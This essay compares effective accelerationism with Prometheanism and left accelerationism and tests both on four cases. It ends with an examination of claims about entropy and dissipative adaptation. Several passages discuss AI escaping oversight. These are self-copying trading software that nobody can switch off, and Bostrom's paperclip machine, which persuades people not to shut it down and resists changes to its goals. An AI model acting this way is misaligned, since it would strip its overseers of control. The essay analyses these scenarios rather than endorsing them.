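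In *Artificial reason*, a review of the collection in Radical Philosophy, Newson (2026) explains that Wolfendale counts a system as autonomous only if it can choose which problems to solve. Animals and current AI systems fail that test, though a future machine could pass it. Newson doubts that he can draw the line there. Wolfendale says that language makes reason possible, but he also says that large language models merely mimic it. She asks why a dog's lack of language should rule out reason if a system's fluent speech isn't evidence of it. Her objection doesn't quite succeed, because language could be necessary for reason without being sufficient. But Wolfendale then has to say what else is needed, and he can't assume that dogs lack it.

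O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, complains that Negarestani leaves out feeling and art. A painter, for example, may work by rules she makes up as she goes and could never state. He also suggests that, from Brassier's point of view, Negarestani might be covertly reintroducing a difference in kind between humans and everything else under the name of reason. The suspicion seems fair to critics of humanism who echo others and to its defenders alike, since reason now sets humans apart as human nature used to. Negarestani can reply that anyone who argues against reason has to use it. That is a good answer to someone who rejects reason, but O'Sullivan claims only that there is more to people than reasoning.

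### Maximal mastery

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned Prometheanism into a political programme. Their 2013 manifesto called for "maximal mastery" without claiming that planners could predict everything. Libcom's *What's wrong with Prometheanism?* notes that they replaced the mathematician Laplace's fully predictable universe with complex systems and judgements of probability. It treats this as a minor adjustment, but the change could make a large practical difference, because planners who expect surprises have a reason to build in ways of correcting the plan. Williams wrote elsewhere that political action should work "with the contingencies it discovers only in the course of its acting".

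In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams demanded automation, shorter hours and a basic income. They also wanted to weaken the belief that people must earn their worth by working. Each demand supports the others. Automation alone would put people out of work, so they would need another source of income. If that income is enough to live on, they can refuse bad jobs, and employers then have to raise wages or buy machines. But voters who think idleness is shameful are unlikely to support paying people who don't work. Srnicek and Williams expected the campaign to take decades. They followed the example of neoliberal economists, who had built up think tanks and a network of friendly journalists long before any government adopted their ideas.

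Srnicek and Williams see the need to earn a wage as an arrangement that people made and could change, though most people experience it as a fact of life. This links their argument to Brassier's.

In *Brometheanism*, Galloway objects that Srnicek and Williams never really say which machines they mean. They mention open-source designs, 3D printing and big data, but don't examine the technology that companies actually use. He also points out that automation changes the work that remains, since it can make some jobs less skilled, send others to cheaper countries and create new ones for the specialists who maintain the machines. Srnicek and Williams propose a basic income as their answer to unemployment, but this works only if the income arrives by the time the jobs go, and companies can buy machines before a parliament introduces it.

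### What follows from having no known limit

Brassier's definition commits him only to the view that there is no reason to assume a limit in advance. He can still accept that we may run into one, and that a change may be a bad idea even when it is possible.

Morning sickness is a natural part of many pregnancies, and Brassier would be right to say that this is no reason to put up with it. From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in an estimated 10,000 babies or more. Treating nausea crossed no sacred boundary, and doctors now have safer drugs for it. Prometheanism addresses the objection that pregnant women ought to suffer, but it doesn't help a doctor judge whether a particular pill is safe.

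Having no reason to think a problem is unsolvable does not show that a particular solution will work. A patient may have no reason to assume that her cancer is incurable and no reason to believe that a certain clinic can cure it.

Brassier's argument does change what opponents of a technology have to show. They must say whom it would harm or wrong, because "it's unnatural" is no longer enough. This is a gain, since people have used that objection against contraception and in vitro fertilisation. But the technology's supporters also have something to prove, and Brassier says little about how they could do it. He quotes the novelist J.G. Ballard's remark that "all progress is savage and violent", and replies that some savageries are better than others and that people have to tell them apart. He doesn't explain how, except to say that they should remake the world "on a more rational basis".

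His idea of freedom could supply part of the answer. If being free depends on being able to revise one's rules, people should be especially careful about changes they can't undo, and most of all about changes that might leave nobody to revise the rules. Negarestani says something close to this when he argues that commitments should preserve or widen the scope for further construction. By that test, a nuclear war would be about the worst thing people could do, but the test is much less useful for deciding whether to flood one valley to supply electricity to the next.

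### Better by what standard?

In *Accelerationism*, a chapter of their book *Prometheus and Gaia*, Fluss and Frim (2022) ask whether the premises of contemporary Prometheanism are true and express impatience with jargon such as "abductive non-monotonicity". They argue in the book that both admirers of technology and ecological thinkers who revere the Earth are anti-humanist, because each group puts something else above human welfare and reason. Their objection raises the problem of how to judge whether a change is an improvement. If human beings have a stable nature, a change is an improvement when it serves the needs of that nature, but otherwise there seems to be no standard for judging it.

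Newson gives a practical example of this problem. Wolfendale supports access to hormones and surgery for people who want to change their sexual characteristics. Newson compares these with Grok, Elon Musk's AI system, which let users make pornographic images of real people. Both give people new powers. Someone who defends hormones and surgery but condemns the images will probably appeal to distress and equality, and that appeal makes sense only because human beings have certain kinds of bodies and feelings.

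Newson also offers the Prometheans a good reply. They can accept that people have a nature at any given time, but say that it changes. An optician doesn't need a theory of what human eyes must always be like to help a patient who wants to read. People can make most decisions about technology in the same way, by looking at their current needs.

But the reply fails when a change would alter the needs themselves. If a treatment removed the desire for company, the people treated would have lost something important by today's standards, but they wouldn't miss it. A fixed human nature would settle the matter if philosophers could agree on what it contained, but past attempts to define it give little reason for confidence. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people were slaves by nature.

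Wolfendale would judge the treatment by its effect on freedom. He argues that rational beings, whatever else they want, ought to care about their own freedom and that of others. The treatment would be bad if it left people less able to question and change their lives. Newson replies that Wolfendale has only renamed what older philosophers called the good, and that his supposedly free people aren't free to give up freedom. I don't think this defeats Wolfendale's argument, because a fixed standard can still be useful, but it does mean that one goal is exempt from revision. Newson's political objection is more damaging. Wolfendale thinks that individuals can transform themselves only with the help of collective change, which is meant to lead to socialism. But a right-wing accelerationist could treat that dependence on others as another natural obstacle to overcome.

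Noys agrees with Fluss and Frim, and traces the problem to Nietzsche. He thinks that left accelerationists combined left-wing ethics with an irrationalist theory of knowledge, which relies on will and choice where it should rely on reason. That seems unfair to Brassier, who explicitly rejects voluntarism. Noys says that even the accelerationists who turned to reason and Hegel still rely on will. To prove him wrong, Brassier would have to explain what makes a reason good apart from the fact that people accept it, and the 2014 essay doesn't explain this.

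### Whose Prometheus?

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui objects instead that the Prometheans have made one Greek myth universal. In the Greek story, technology begins with a theft from the gods. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Hui compares it with the Chinese myths of Fuxi, Nüwa and Shennong, in which divine ancestors create people or teach them skills such as farming, without any rebellion. He argues that every culture connects its techniques with its own ideas about the cosmos and morality, a connection he calls a "cosmotechnics". In his view, Prometheans who apply their own cosmotechnics to the whole world risk a subtle kind of colonialism. He wants there to be more than one way of developing modern technology, without China having to abandon it.

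Brassier's argument depends on the claim that the world has no author and no ordained order, not on the name Prometheus. Chinese myth has a similar thief, Gun, who stole a magical soil from the supreme god to hold back a flood. The god had him killed for it.

Neither reply refutes Hui's main point, though. Someone who believes good craftsmen fit their work to the order of the cosmos won't agree that nature offers no guidance. Brassier would ask that person for a justification, and Hui could ask who decides what counts as one. The two sides can still reason with each other. A doctor trained in Beijing and one trained in Paris can argue about whether a treatment works, and either can change her mind, which is all Sellars's account of reasoning requires. But they may find it much harder to agree on what the treatment is for.

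### Start-up copy

A critic writing on Arcade, a Stanford Humanities Center website, says in *A Tale of Two Prometheuses (II)* that "maximal mastery" could easily pass for a Silicon Valley start-up's advertising copy. Andreessen's wish to make the unknown "bow before man" lends this some support. The critic prefers the Prometheus of the poet Percy Shelley, who wrote *Prometheus Unbound* in 1819. Shelley thought that labour-saving inventions had made inequality worse because people lacked the imagination to share out the benefits. "Man, having enslaved the elements, remains himself a slave," he wrote. The critic concludes that a revolution can't simply take over capitalist technology and would have to replace much of it, using renewable energy instead of fossil fuels and nuclear power, and mixed crops instead of industrial farming.

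The Prometheans can answer that movements with similar slogans can have different politics. Brassier called the programme set out in the National Science Foundation's report a "Prometheanism of the right". Srnicek and Williams wanted authority under collective control, which few start-up founders would offer the public. But in the same manifesto they defended a place for "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion", and a reader could reasonably ask who would be included.

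Galloway asks who would decide how to use the hydrogen bomb and the contraceptive pill if both are equally Promethean. He finds an answer in the version of the myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. Epimetheus, the brother of Prometheus, gives speed and strength to the animals but forgets about people, so Prometheus steals fire and technical skill for them. People still fight one another, so Zeus sends Hermes to give them respect and a sense of justice. Hermes gives these to everyone, unlike knowledge of medicine, which only some people need.

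On this reading, decisions about technology belong to everybody. Srnicek and Williams would find it hard to object, since they want collective control, but they would still have to explain how millions of people could exercise it. In *Inventing the Future* they decline to name a proper form of organisation and hope for an "ecology of organizations" instead.

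## How the two differ, tested on four cases

Effective accelerationists and Prometheans both deny that nature or tradition should hold technology back. They disagree about what should direct it instead.

| | Effective accelerationism | Prometheanism |
|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Technocapital | People who reason together and revise their rules |
| What makes a change good? | Civilisation grows and uses more energy (Verdon), or goods become cheaper (Andreessen) | People can justify it, and it leaves them freer |
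| What is capitalism for? | It is the engine of progress | It built modern technology and now restricts it (Srnicek and Williams) |
| Where do human beings fit? | They carry consciousness, which machines might carry later (Verdon), or they are the machine's masters (Andreessen) | They matter because they can reason, and their species may change |
| What counts as failure? | Stagnation, or the end of conscious life | Obeying a limit or a process that nobody can justify |

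The entry on capitalism comes from the left accelerationists, because Brassier's definition of Prometheanism doesn't mention an economic system.

### Who drew the comparison

The two camps seem to have said little about each other. Brassier published his essay eight years before e/acc existed. Andreessen's list of patron saints includes Land but none of the Prometheans. Ten years after the manifesto, in The Blockchain Socialist's *What is Left Accelerationism and Post-Work*, Srnicek mentioned e/acc only in passing, as one of many labels people on Twitter had made by putting a letter in front of "acc". He liked the inventiveness but found most of the variants uninteresting. He said the word doesn't specify what to accelerate, so an enthusiast for cryptocurrency or AI can attach it to whatever he already wants. Srnicek was no longer sure that it described him.

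Noys opposes both camps. His 2025 essay describes e/acc as accelerationism's return in the corporate world, with the aim of spreading human consciousness, or whatever replaces it, through the universe. He argues that accelerationists in general turn technology into a myth, lose sight of who controls it, and offer only the "pseudo-solution of merging with technology". A worker with a chip in her head would still need to know who owned the software. He thinks left accelerationists were right to criticise the left's fear of machines, but mostly replaced that fear with an equally uncritical enthusiasm.

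In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Mattie Colquhoun, posting as XG, called e/acc "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal optimism about markets. The comparison with neoliberalism fits the movement's policy demands, but it leaves out the expectation that machines will inherit the galaxy, which most people who like free markets don't share.

It is mostly commentators who describe the two as rivals. In the cases below, some verdicts come from a text and others are inferences from what each side says elsewhere.

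### A cure for ageing

Suppose a company develops an injection that stops people from ageing. They can still die in accidents, but at eighty they are as healthy as they were at thirty.

Both sides would approve of a drug that prevented most deaths from old age. On the Promethean side, Brassier comes close to saying so when he denies that life needs death to give it meaning, and Srnicek and Williams wrote in their manifesto of expanding beyond "our immediate bodily forms". E/acc's approval is inferred from Andreessen's claim that delaying a life-saving AI is a form of murder, since the same reasoning would presumably apply to the drug.

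Verdon's theory does give him one reason to hesitate, because he thinks civilisation evolves, and evolution depends on turnover. If nobody grew old, the people who run today's companies might stay in charge for centuries. He could reply that new companies can displace old ones without anyone dying.

The two sides would start to disagree when the injection went on sale at, say, $200,000 a year. Andreessen would expect competition to lower the price. Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that people have to build freedom out of institutions and physical infrastructure, because removing constraints isn't enough, and that it has to reach everyone. He and Williams call this "synthetic freedom". By that standard, a cure that only the rich could afford would be a partial success, and Srnicek would probably want public clinics to supply it.

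### A technology nobody can govern

Suppose a trading firm releases software that earns its own money, rents its own servers and copies itself. Every company that runs a copy makes a profit, so the software spreads, and after a few years nobody can switch it off.

In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, Wolf Tivy describes e/acc's aim as speeding up AGI by any means necessary while preventing any one party or government from controlling the process. On that description, the software's independence would count in its favour. Verdon has a reason to agree, since he thinks whoever controls a whole system can corrupt it. But he also holds that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and here the victims would have nobody to sue. It is unclear which view he would give up, so e/acc's approval is an inference, and a weak one in his case.

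Srnicek and Williams would count the software as a failure even if it made everyone richer, because they argued for mastery over society and the software would take some of it away. Negarestani would probably agree. Kronic and Avanessian summarised him as committed to being "impersonally piloted, not by capital" but by a programme of reason that people can revise together. Nobody can revise the trading software or ask it to justify a trade.

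### Land against the left

Land thinks this software is only an extreme case of what capitalism already does. His objection to left accelerationism, that technology can't be separated from capitalism, rests on what he calls "means-ends reversal", in which people end up serving the tools they made to serve them. For example, a factory owner buys a machine to meet the demand for shirts. To pay for it, he has to sell more shirts than people want, so he hires advertisers to increase demand. In a passage that Palladium quotes, Land says this happens throughout modern society, until accumulating resources becomes a goal in itself.

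Tivy once told Land that people had to make sure the system kept serving human purposes, and Land politely called him a monkey socialist. Tivy now thinks Land was mostly right. He describes meeting a start-up founder who claimed to be on the side of humans against machines, but who had put algorithms in charge of important decisions because he didn't trust people to make them. Tivy sees the same distrust in the rule of law and double-entry bookkeeping, which also replace personal judgement with procedure. Their usefulness is partly why the process is so hard to resist.

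The left has several replies. In an interview with Gureev (2018), Srnicek called accelerationism "a very Marxist project", based on the belief that capitalism builds the foundations of whatever comes after it. Newson reports that Wolfendale wants the move to post-capitalism to resemble the one from feudalism to capitalism, a complex process that people can speed up. Merchants and banks grew up inside feudal Europe and outlasted it, so institutions can survive the system that produced them, but that doesn't show they would keep growing at the same rate under a different one.

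Srnicek also told The Blockchain Socialist that a technology has possibilities its designers never intended. His example was the inventor of the machine gun, who thought the weapon was so terrible it would end war. If inventors can't determine how people will use their inventions, neither can the capitalists who pay for them. But the example supports Land's view at least as much. Nobody else controlled the machine gun either, and it spread because each army that adopted it pressured the others to do the same.

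Srnicek's other reply is that capitalism isn't accelerating. It freed peasants from their lords, but it also left them without land, so they had to sell their labour to survive. He thinks most people are still constrained this way. He also pointed out that growth in productivity and output has slowed in the leading economies since the 1970s, and that fewer people are starting businesses. He said life changed faster during the Industrial Revolution than it does now, even if it doesn't feel that way. If he is right, Land describes capitalism as faster than it now is. But Srnicek allowed that AI, the technology Land and Verdon care about most, might be an exception.

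He also accused Land of contradicting his own earlier work. In the 1990s, Land expected capital to dissolve every identity and social structure. Land later began to defend racial hierarchies, which by his earlier reasoning capital should also dissolve.

Land is right that markets can produce growth without a planner, and the left accelerationists never describe an equally powerful replacement. But he also claims that no other system could keep technology advancing. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, without any prospective customers. Planned economies have a mixed record. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell far behind the United States in computers. A government can clearly advance a single technology without a market, but it is much less clear that it could do so across a whole economy for decades.

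Srnicek has since told The Blockchain Socialist that if he wants to accelerate anything, it is freedom. That goal avoids the dispute, because someone who holds it can give up some growth for shorter hours or more say at work and doesn't need to prove that socialism would be faster.

### A ten-year wait

Suppose doctors learn to edit embryos so that the children are much less likely to suffer from depression. A country's parliament hears evidence for a year, then bans the treatment for ten years. During the ban, researchers will follow the treated children already born abroad.

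Effective accelerationists would object to the ten-year wait, though this is an inference from their stated view on AI. In Truthdig, Émile Torres quotes Verdon's remark that "deceleration is the real killer" and traces this thinking to Extropianism, an older libertarian movement that wanted to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding about a new technology must count the harm of not having it. A parliament that considered only side effects would ignore the children born during the wait who later develop a depression that the treatment would have prevented. But the principle requires counting both kinds of harm, and delay could still be the less harmful choice.

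A Promethean could accept the ban, though this is an inference from Brassier's position. He rejects only predetermined limits, and a ban that ends when the evidence comes in isn't one. The reason for the ban matters more to him than its length. If members of parliament voted for it because they thought embryos were sacred, he would object to even a one-year ban. If they renewed it every decade without reading the results, he should object to that too.

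Srnicek takes a similar view of the environment. The host of The Blockchain Socialist asked him about degrowth, whose supporters want economies to produce less to limit climate change, and about the neo-Luddites, who take their name from the English workers who smashed textile machines. Srnicek said that, suitably interpreted, he agreed with almost all of it. In his view the original Luddites were fighting employers, not machines, and he objected only to people who condemn all technology. He also said that resource limits depend on how efficiently people use technology, so they can move, although nobody knows how soon. Someone who believes this can respect a limit today while working to remove it. That would be very hard for someone who thinks delay is what really kills people.

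### Machines that replace people

In the last case, machines become better than people at every kind of thinking. They take over the companies, then the laboratories and governments. Human beings gradually die out, and the machines settle other stars.

According to Truthdig, Verdon put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", which is hard to square with his claim on Fridman's podcast that nobody can calculate the odds. He also wrote that e/acc aims to minimise the risk to "life itself, as a whole", which could continue without human beings. He and a colleague called the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome", and the *Notes* add that consciousness will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. On this view, replacement by machines that feel nothing would be the worst outcome, but replacement by conscious machines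 would not. Verdon hopes instead that people will merge with AI, which he calls the "transhumanist path forward". Andreessen insists that the machine works for us, so he would presumably see either kind of replacement as a failure.

Torres argues that this puts Verdon much closer to his opponents than he admits. Verdon says his lack of loyalty to biology sets e/acc apart from transhumanism. Torres replies that most transhumanists and the leading longtermists have no such loyalty either. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks preserving humanity forever as it is now might waste its potential. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, considers it a catastrophe if machines replace biological minds and lack consciousness. Torres calls the quarrel a family dispute over the odds. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, said he was basically e/acc about everything except the attempt to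 build human-level AI.

The comparison is fair, and it shows how much both sides depend on whether an AI system is conscious, which nobody can yet determine. A company could ask its system, but one that had learned from human writing could give a fluent answer either way. Torres thinks both movements are dangerous whether or not the machines they build are conscious. Parents who heard that strangers would replace their children would not be reassured to learn that the strangers were equally conscious.

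Tivy begins his essay in Palladium by asking whether machines should exterminate and replace humanity. When he put such questions to accelerationists, he found two groups. The optimists said that technology had always been good for people and AI would be the best yet, but few of them seemed curious about how anyone would control it. The people he calls honest extinctionists had thought about it harder. They said that technology had been good for people because people had a monopoly on intelligence, which AI would end. Something similar happened to horses, which had plenty of work during the first century of steam power because engines couldn't yet pull a cart down a lane.

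Tivy thinks nobody has refuted this argument, but he rejects the extinctionists' conclusion. He says they play a "double game" by calling the outcome inevitable to discourage resistance and then asking people to embrace it. He also uses Land's own theory against them. Evolution and markets work because small units look after themselves, so a young man who forgoes children to serve the future of intelligence is behaving in a way that evolution would weed out. Tivy advises people to stop worrying about the destiny of the species and become more capable and ambitious in their own lives.

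This may be good advice for someone paralysed by the subject, but it does little about the replacement itself. Tivy concedes that ambitious people pursuing their own plans might drive humanity to extinction, and calls that "part of the game". He gives readers a choice between looking after their own affairs and worrying about the fate of the cosmos. The Prometheans are interested in the laws and treaties that people make together, which lie between the two.

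### Clever enough for any goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis is the standard objection to accelerationists who might still hope that very intelligent machines would be good successors because of their intelligence.

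Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at obtaining steel and at persuading people not to switch it off. It never acquires a reason to adopt another goal, because it judges every proposal, including a new goal, by how many paperclips would result. He also argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things along the way, such as more resources, more intelligence and protection against attempts to alter their goals.

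If the thesis is right, a smarter civilisation isn't necessarily a better one. The thesis also raises a problem for Verdon's measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. A machine that turned whole planets into paperclips would rank high on the scale because it would use an enormous amount of energy. But if the machine wasn't conscious, it would also have brought about what Verdon calls the worst possible outcome. To keep his concern for consciousness, Verdon has to admit that energy use doesn't measure it.

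The thesis does not defeat e/acc altogether, because it concerns only what is possible, not what companies will actually build. Companies choose how to train their systems, and perhaps they will choose well. But an accelerationist who gives this answer is now relying on the companies and their customers rather than on intelligence.

Land made a bolder reply in a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", where he denied that intelligence and goals are independent. Better thinking helps with nearly every goal, so an advanced mind has a reason to improve its thinking whatever else it wants. Land also observed that in nature, ends begin as means. Animals needed sugar to survive, for instance, and people now enjoy it in drinks that do them no good. He expected intelligence to become an end in the same way. In a later essay, which Palladium quotes, he asked whether a mind that held itself back could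 ever outperform one that didn't.

But a paperclip machine that gave up making paperclips to think would be failing by its own standard. Evolution has turned means into ends, but those ends include gossip and dancing as well as curiosity, so nothing singles out intelligence. Even if Land is right, his reply can reassure only people who, like him, don't mind if humanity disappears. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would have no reason to leave people alone while they were using land and electricity it could use itself.

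### Reason instead of capability

Inhumanists expect a successor to be more than clever. For Wolfendale, it must also choose its own goals. Newson thinks this choice never ends, because people reason in language, and language can always be extended to raise new questions about any belief or aim. The paperclip machine never questions its final goal. In Wolfendale's terms, it solves problems very well but isn't autonomous, and its "goal" is only a way of describing what it does.

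If such a machine replaced humanity, Wolfendale could therefore call it a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to ask whether paperclips were worth making. This verdict is an inference, since he doesn't discuss this exact case in the passages Newson describes. Verdon's energy measure provides no basis for the same verdict, which gives inhumanism an advantage here.

The advantage helps only in judging the machine, not in stopping it. Bostrom said that his thesis was about intelligence, and that "reason" might mean something richer. He discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom replied that even if it is, someone could have such a preference and still be a formidable planner. Likewise,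 a machine might be unreasonable by Wolfendale's standard and still outwit everyone who meets it.

So engineers would have to build machines that really question their own goals, even though, if Bostrom is right, a capable planner would resist having its goals changed. Engineers would also need to know when they had succeeded, but they would have no test, because Wolfendale does not accept fluent speech as proof.

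Suppose they manage it anyway. If Wolfendale is right that rational beings ought to care about everyone's freedom, the machines would understand why it was wrong to exterminate people. His argument, which Newson quotes, starts from the claim that the only thing that necessarily matters is that "something must matter". Much more argument is needed to get from that claim to caring about the freedom of others. A machine could value its own freedom and regard human beings as an obstacle to it. The citizens of ancient Athens regularly gave and asked for reasons, yet most of them saw nothing wrong with owning slaves. Later critics of slavery could build on that habit of argument, but abolition took more than two thousand years, and a machine might do something irreversible within hours.

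The replacement might also be peaceful. People could have fewer children in each generation and hand over more of their work to machines that reasoned better than they did, until the last humans died in comfort. Inhumanists would find this harder to condemn, because reason would carry on. O'Sullivan quotes Negarestani's claim that anyone who commits to being human starts "erasing its canonical portrait backwards from the future". Negarestani means erasing the traditional picture of humanity, not humans themselves, but his theory doesn't explain why humans would have to survive.

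O'Sullivan's complaint that Negarestani leaves out feeling points to a difference between Verdon and Wolfendale that is easy to miss because both are indifferent to biology. Verdon wants his successors to be conscious, while Wolfendale, in Newson's account, asks for language and reason but not consciousness. A machine that argued perfectly and felt nothing could therefore satisfy Wolfendale, though it would horrify Verdon. If a machine instead spent eternity in unthinking bliss, it would keep consciousness alive, as Verdon wants, but Wolfendale would see no freedom in it.

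### The same view twice?

Some critics think these differences matter less than the resemblance. In *Accelerationism*, Fluss and Frim present Land and Brassier as sharing the same Promethean myth, although they note that Land wants to intensify capitalism and Brassier wants to get past it. They object that both camps have stopped asking what is good for individual human beings. Noys compares accelerationism to Futurism, which had a proto-fascist wing in Italy and a more left-wing version in Russia. He thinks Futurism's faith in technology as a myth mattered more than these political differences.

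The charge is fair to Verdon and Negarestani, since neither has a firm reason to prefer human beings to successors who met his standard. It is less fair to Andreessen, who wants people to be rich, or to Srnicek, who wants them to have an income and more free time. Both care a great deal about how people live, though they disagree about whether capitalism helps. The critics also overlook the question of control. The two views lead to opposite decisions about the trading software and the ten-year ban, and a government might actually face those decisions.

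Galloway describes the resemblance in more practical terms, calling left accelerationism "precisely what dot-com entrepreneurs want to see from the left". The critic writing for the Stanford Humanities Center asks which modernity and what technology the left accelerationists have in mind, and a start-up founder would gladly supply his own answer. Srnicek can reply that no founder wants the rest of his programme, which includes public control and an income that employers would help to fund. But a founder can welcome the support for automation and lobby against the taxes. If Srnicek and Williams persuaded the public to want the machines but lost the argument about who should own them, they would have helped Andreessen get what he wants.

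## Does physics favour growth?

Verdon argues for building more machines because he believes that nature favours ever greater energy use and intelligence, and that people should side with it. Srnicek's and Andreessen's arguments don't depend on this premise. Its first half is a claim about physics, which readers can compare with the papers it comes from, but its second half is about what people ought to do, which experiments can't settle.

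### Entropy in plain words

A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads out and never gathers into a drop again. The ink molecules move at random, and they have far more scattered arrangements than clustered ones, so they almost always end up scattered. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to an observer, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy almost never falls. In units of Boltzmann's constant, entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely arrangements.

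Dissipation is the conversion of energy that can do work into heat that can't. When a driver brakes, the car's motion becomes warmth in the brake discs. The energy still exists, but it has spread among so many atoms that nobody could use it to get the car moving again.

A living body obeys the second law of thermodynamics, even though it is more orderly than the food it grows from. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains that organisms take in free energy from their surroundings and give off heat. This adds more entropy outside the body than they remove inside it.

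### The price of a copy

Dissipation also makes events hard to undo. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out that each unit of entropy a process adds to its surroundings makes the reverse process about 2.7 times less likely, so ten units make it about 22,000 times less likely. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, gives the example of a billiard ball, which rolls to a stop because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the ball to roll back, the atoms in the cloth would have to return that heat as a push in one direction, which is possible in principle but too unlikely to matter in practice.

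Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this idea to things that copy themselves. He compared a system that contains one replicator and its raw materials with the same system once it contains two replicators. If the new copy hardly ever turns back into raw materials, copying must have produced entropy. In the version he published in 2013, the minimum is:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

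Here Δs is the total entropy that each replication produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Each replicator copies itself at rate g, and a copy spontaneously reverts to its raw materials at rate δ.

Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour, and a copy reverts once in four years. Four years contain about 35,000 hours, so g/δ is about 35,000 and each copy must produce at least 10.5 units of entropy. If the copies lasted twice as long, the minimum would rise by only 0.7 units, because it depends on the logarithm of g/δ.

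The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), and describe an RNA molecule that biochemists had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself quickly. England calculated that copying had to release at least about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and measurements suggested that it released about 10. DNA is much more durable, so the minimum for a DNA version would be 16. The reaction doesn't release that much, so DNA couldn't copy itself this way at the same speed. Some biologists already thought, for other reasons, that life began with RNA, and this result fits their view. England also estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat.

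Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's central relation by a different route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. The relation sets only a minimum for dissipation. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) presents it as a limit on how fast a replicator can grow. More dissipation raises the limit, while more durability and organisation lower it. But a bacterium that merely leaked more heat would need more food and wouldn't divide any faster. The formula doesn't imply that matter seeks to dissipate energy, or that whatever dissipates most will outcompete the rest.

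The *Notes* also treat evolution as a special case of the thermodynamic principle. England's 2013 result can't support that, because his replicators multiply without limit in a closed system. As *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) points out, replicators that all grow exponentially don't undergo selection. Slow copiers become a smaller share of the population, but their numbers keep rising. They start to die out only when they disappear faster than they can replace themselves, for example because food is short.

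Even the minimum may not limit how fast replicators grow and decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that a replicator can't have both a fixed rate of copying and a fixed rate of reverting to its raw materials. If molecules usually broke down into raw materials on their own, the laws of thermodynamics imply that new ones would usually form on their own too, without a parent, so they wouldn't really be replicating.

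Real replicators mostly break down into something else instead of reversing the copying reaction. Water splits RNA into a waste product, and England's four-year figure is the time this takes. He assumed that true reversal would be even slower. Kolchinsky replies that the speed of reversal depends on the concentration of a by-product of copying, and that with enough of it reversal can take about a minute. If a molecule copied itself once an hour and reverted once a minute, its minimum would be ln(1/60), which is negative and so imposes no constraint.

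If δ is the rate at which a replicator dies, the formula is safer but rules out almost nothing. About one *E. coli* cell in 2,000 dies in each generation, so making a copy must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. England estimates that it produces about 330 billion.

### Matter that looks adapted

The *Notes* rely more on a later idea of England's, dissipative adaptation. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) ask which of two futures is more likely for a collection of particles that an outside force keeps pushing.

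In the simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows in a row, separated by equal barriers. Left alone, it is as likely to hop left as right. Now an outside force makes the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together. The particle is most likely to hop left when that barrier is low. The hollow it lands in is also low then, so it gives off the difference in energy as heat. To get back, it has to climb the full height of the barrier, because the hollow and the barrier always move together. So the particle goes left more often than right, and the moves to the left are the ones that give off heat.

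Larger systems can behave in a similar way. Some arrangements of matter absorb more energy from a particular push, much as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's rhythm. That energy can carry the matter over a barrier, and once the energy has escaped as heat, the matter can't easily return. Over time, the matter may look as if someone had tuned it to the push, even if nothing in it can reproduce.

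But heat is only one of several influences. An outcome is also more likely if it covers more microscopic arrangements, if the matter can reach it easily, and if the routes to it all give off about the same amount of heat. Perunov and colleagues claim that more reliable dissipation makes an outcome more likely when everything else is equal. They say explicitly that the likely outcome isn't the one with the highest average dissipation. The *Notes* turn their claim into one about what the universe favours, and omit the condition that everything else is equal.

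The evidence for dissipative adaptation is mostly theoretical. According to *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, from PPEH, an environmental humanities programme at the University of Pennsylvania, England published two experiments in 2017 that supported it. Both were computer simulations. In one, by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, particles under a regular push formed structures that vibrated in time with the push. However, Marsh reports a case from their simulated chemistry in which the particles became less able to absorb energy, and he calls the idea "still somewhat controversial".

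England had allowed for such cases. In a 2015 article, which a commenter on the LessWrong essay quotes, he wrote that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time", and that the most likely result is sometimes a pile of broken shards rather than a vibrating goblet. The article predates e/acc by seven years, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Notes*.

Living things don't always work better when they dissipate more. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. Its efficiency peaked at a moderate fuel concentration and fell when more fuel raised its dissipation. They suspect that natural selection tuned the protein to that range. In their model of a body clock, the rhythm was also steadiest at an intermediate level. *Multiple Pareto-optimal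 solutions of the dissipation-adaptation trade-off* (2024) describes a related compromise in two models of how cells adjust to changes around them, where the best solutions give up some accuracy to reduce dissipation.

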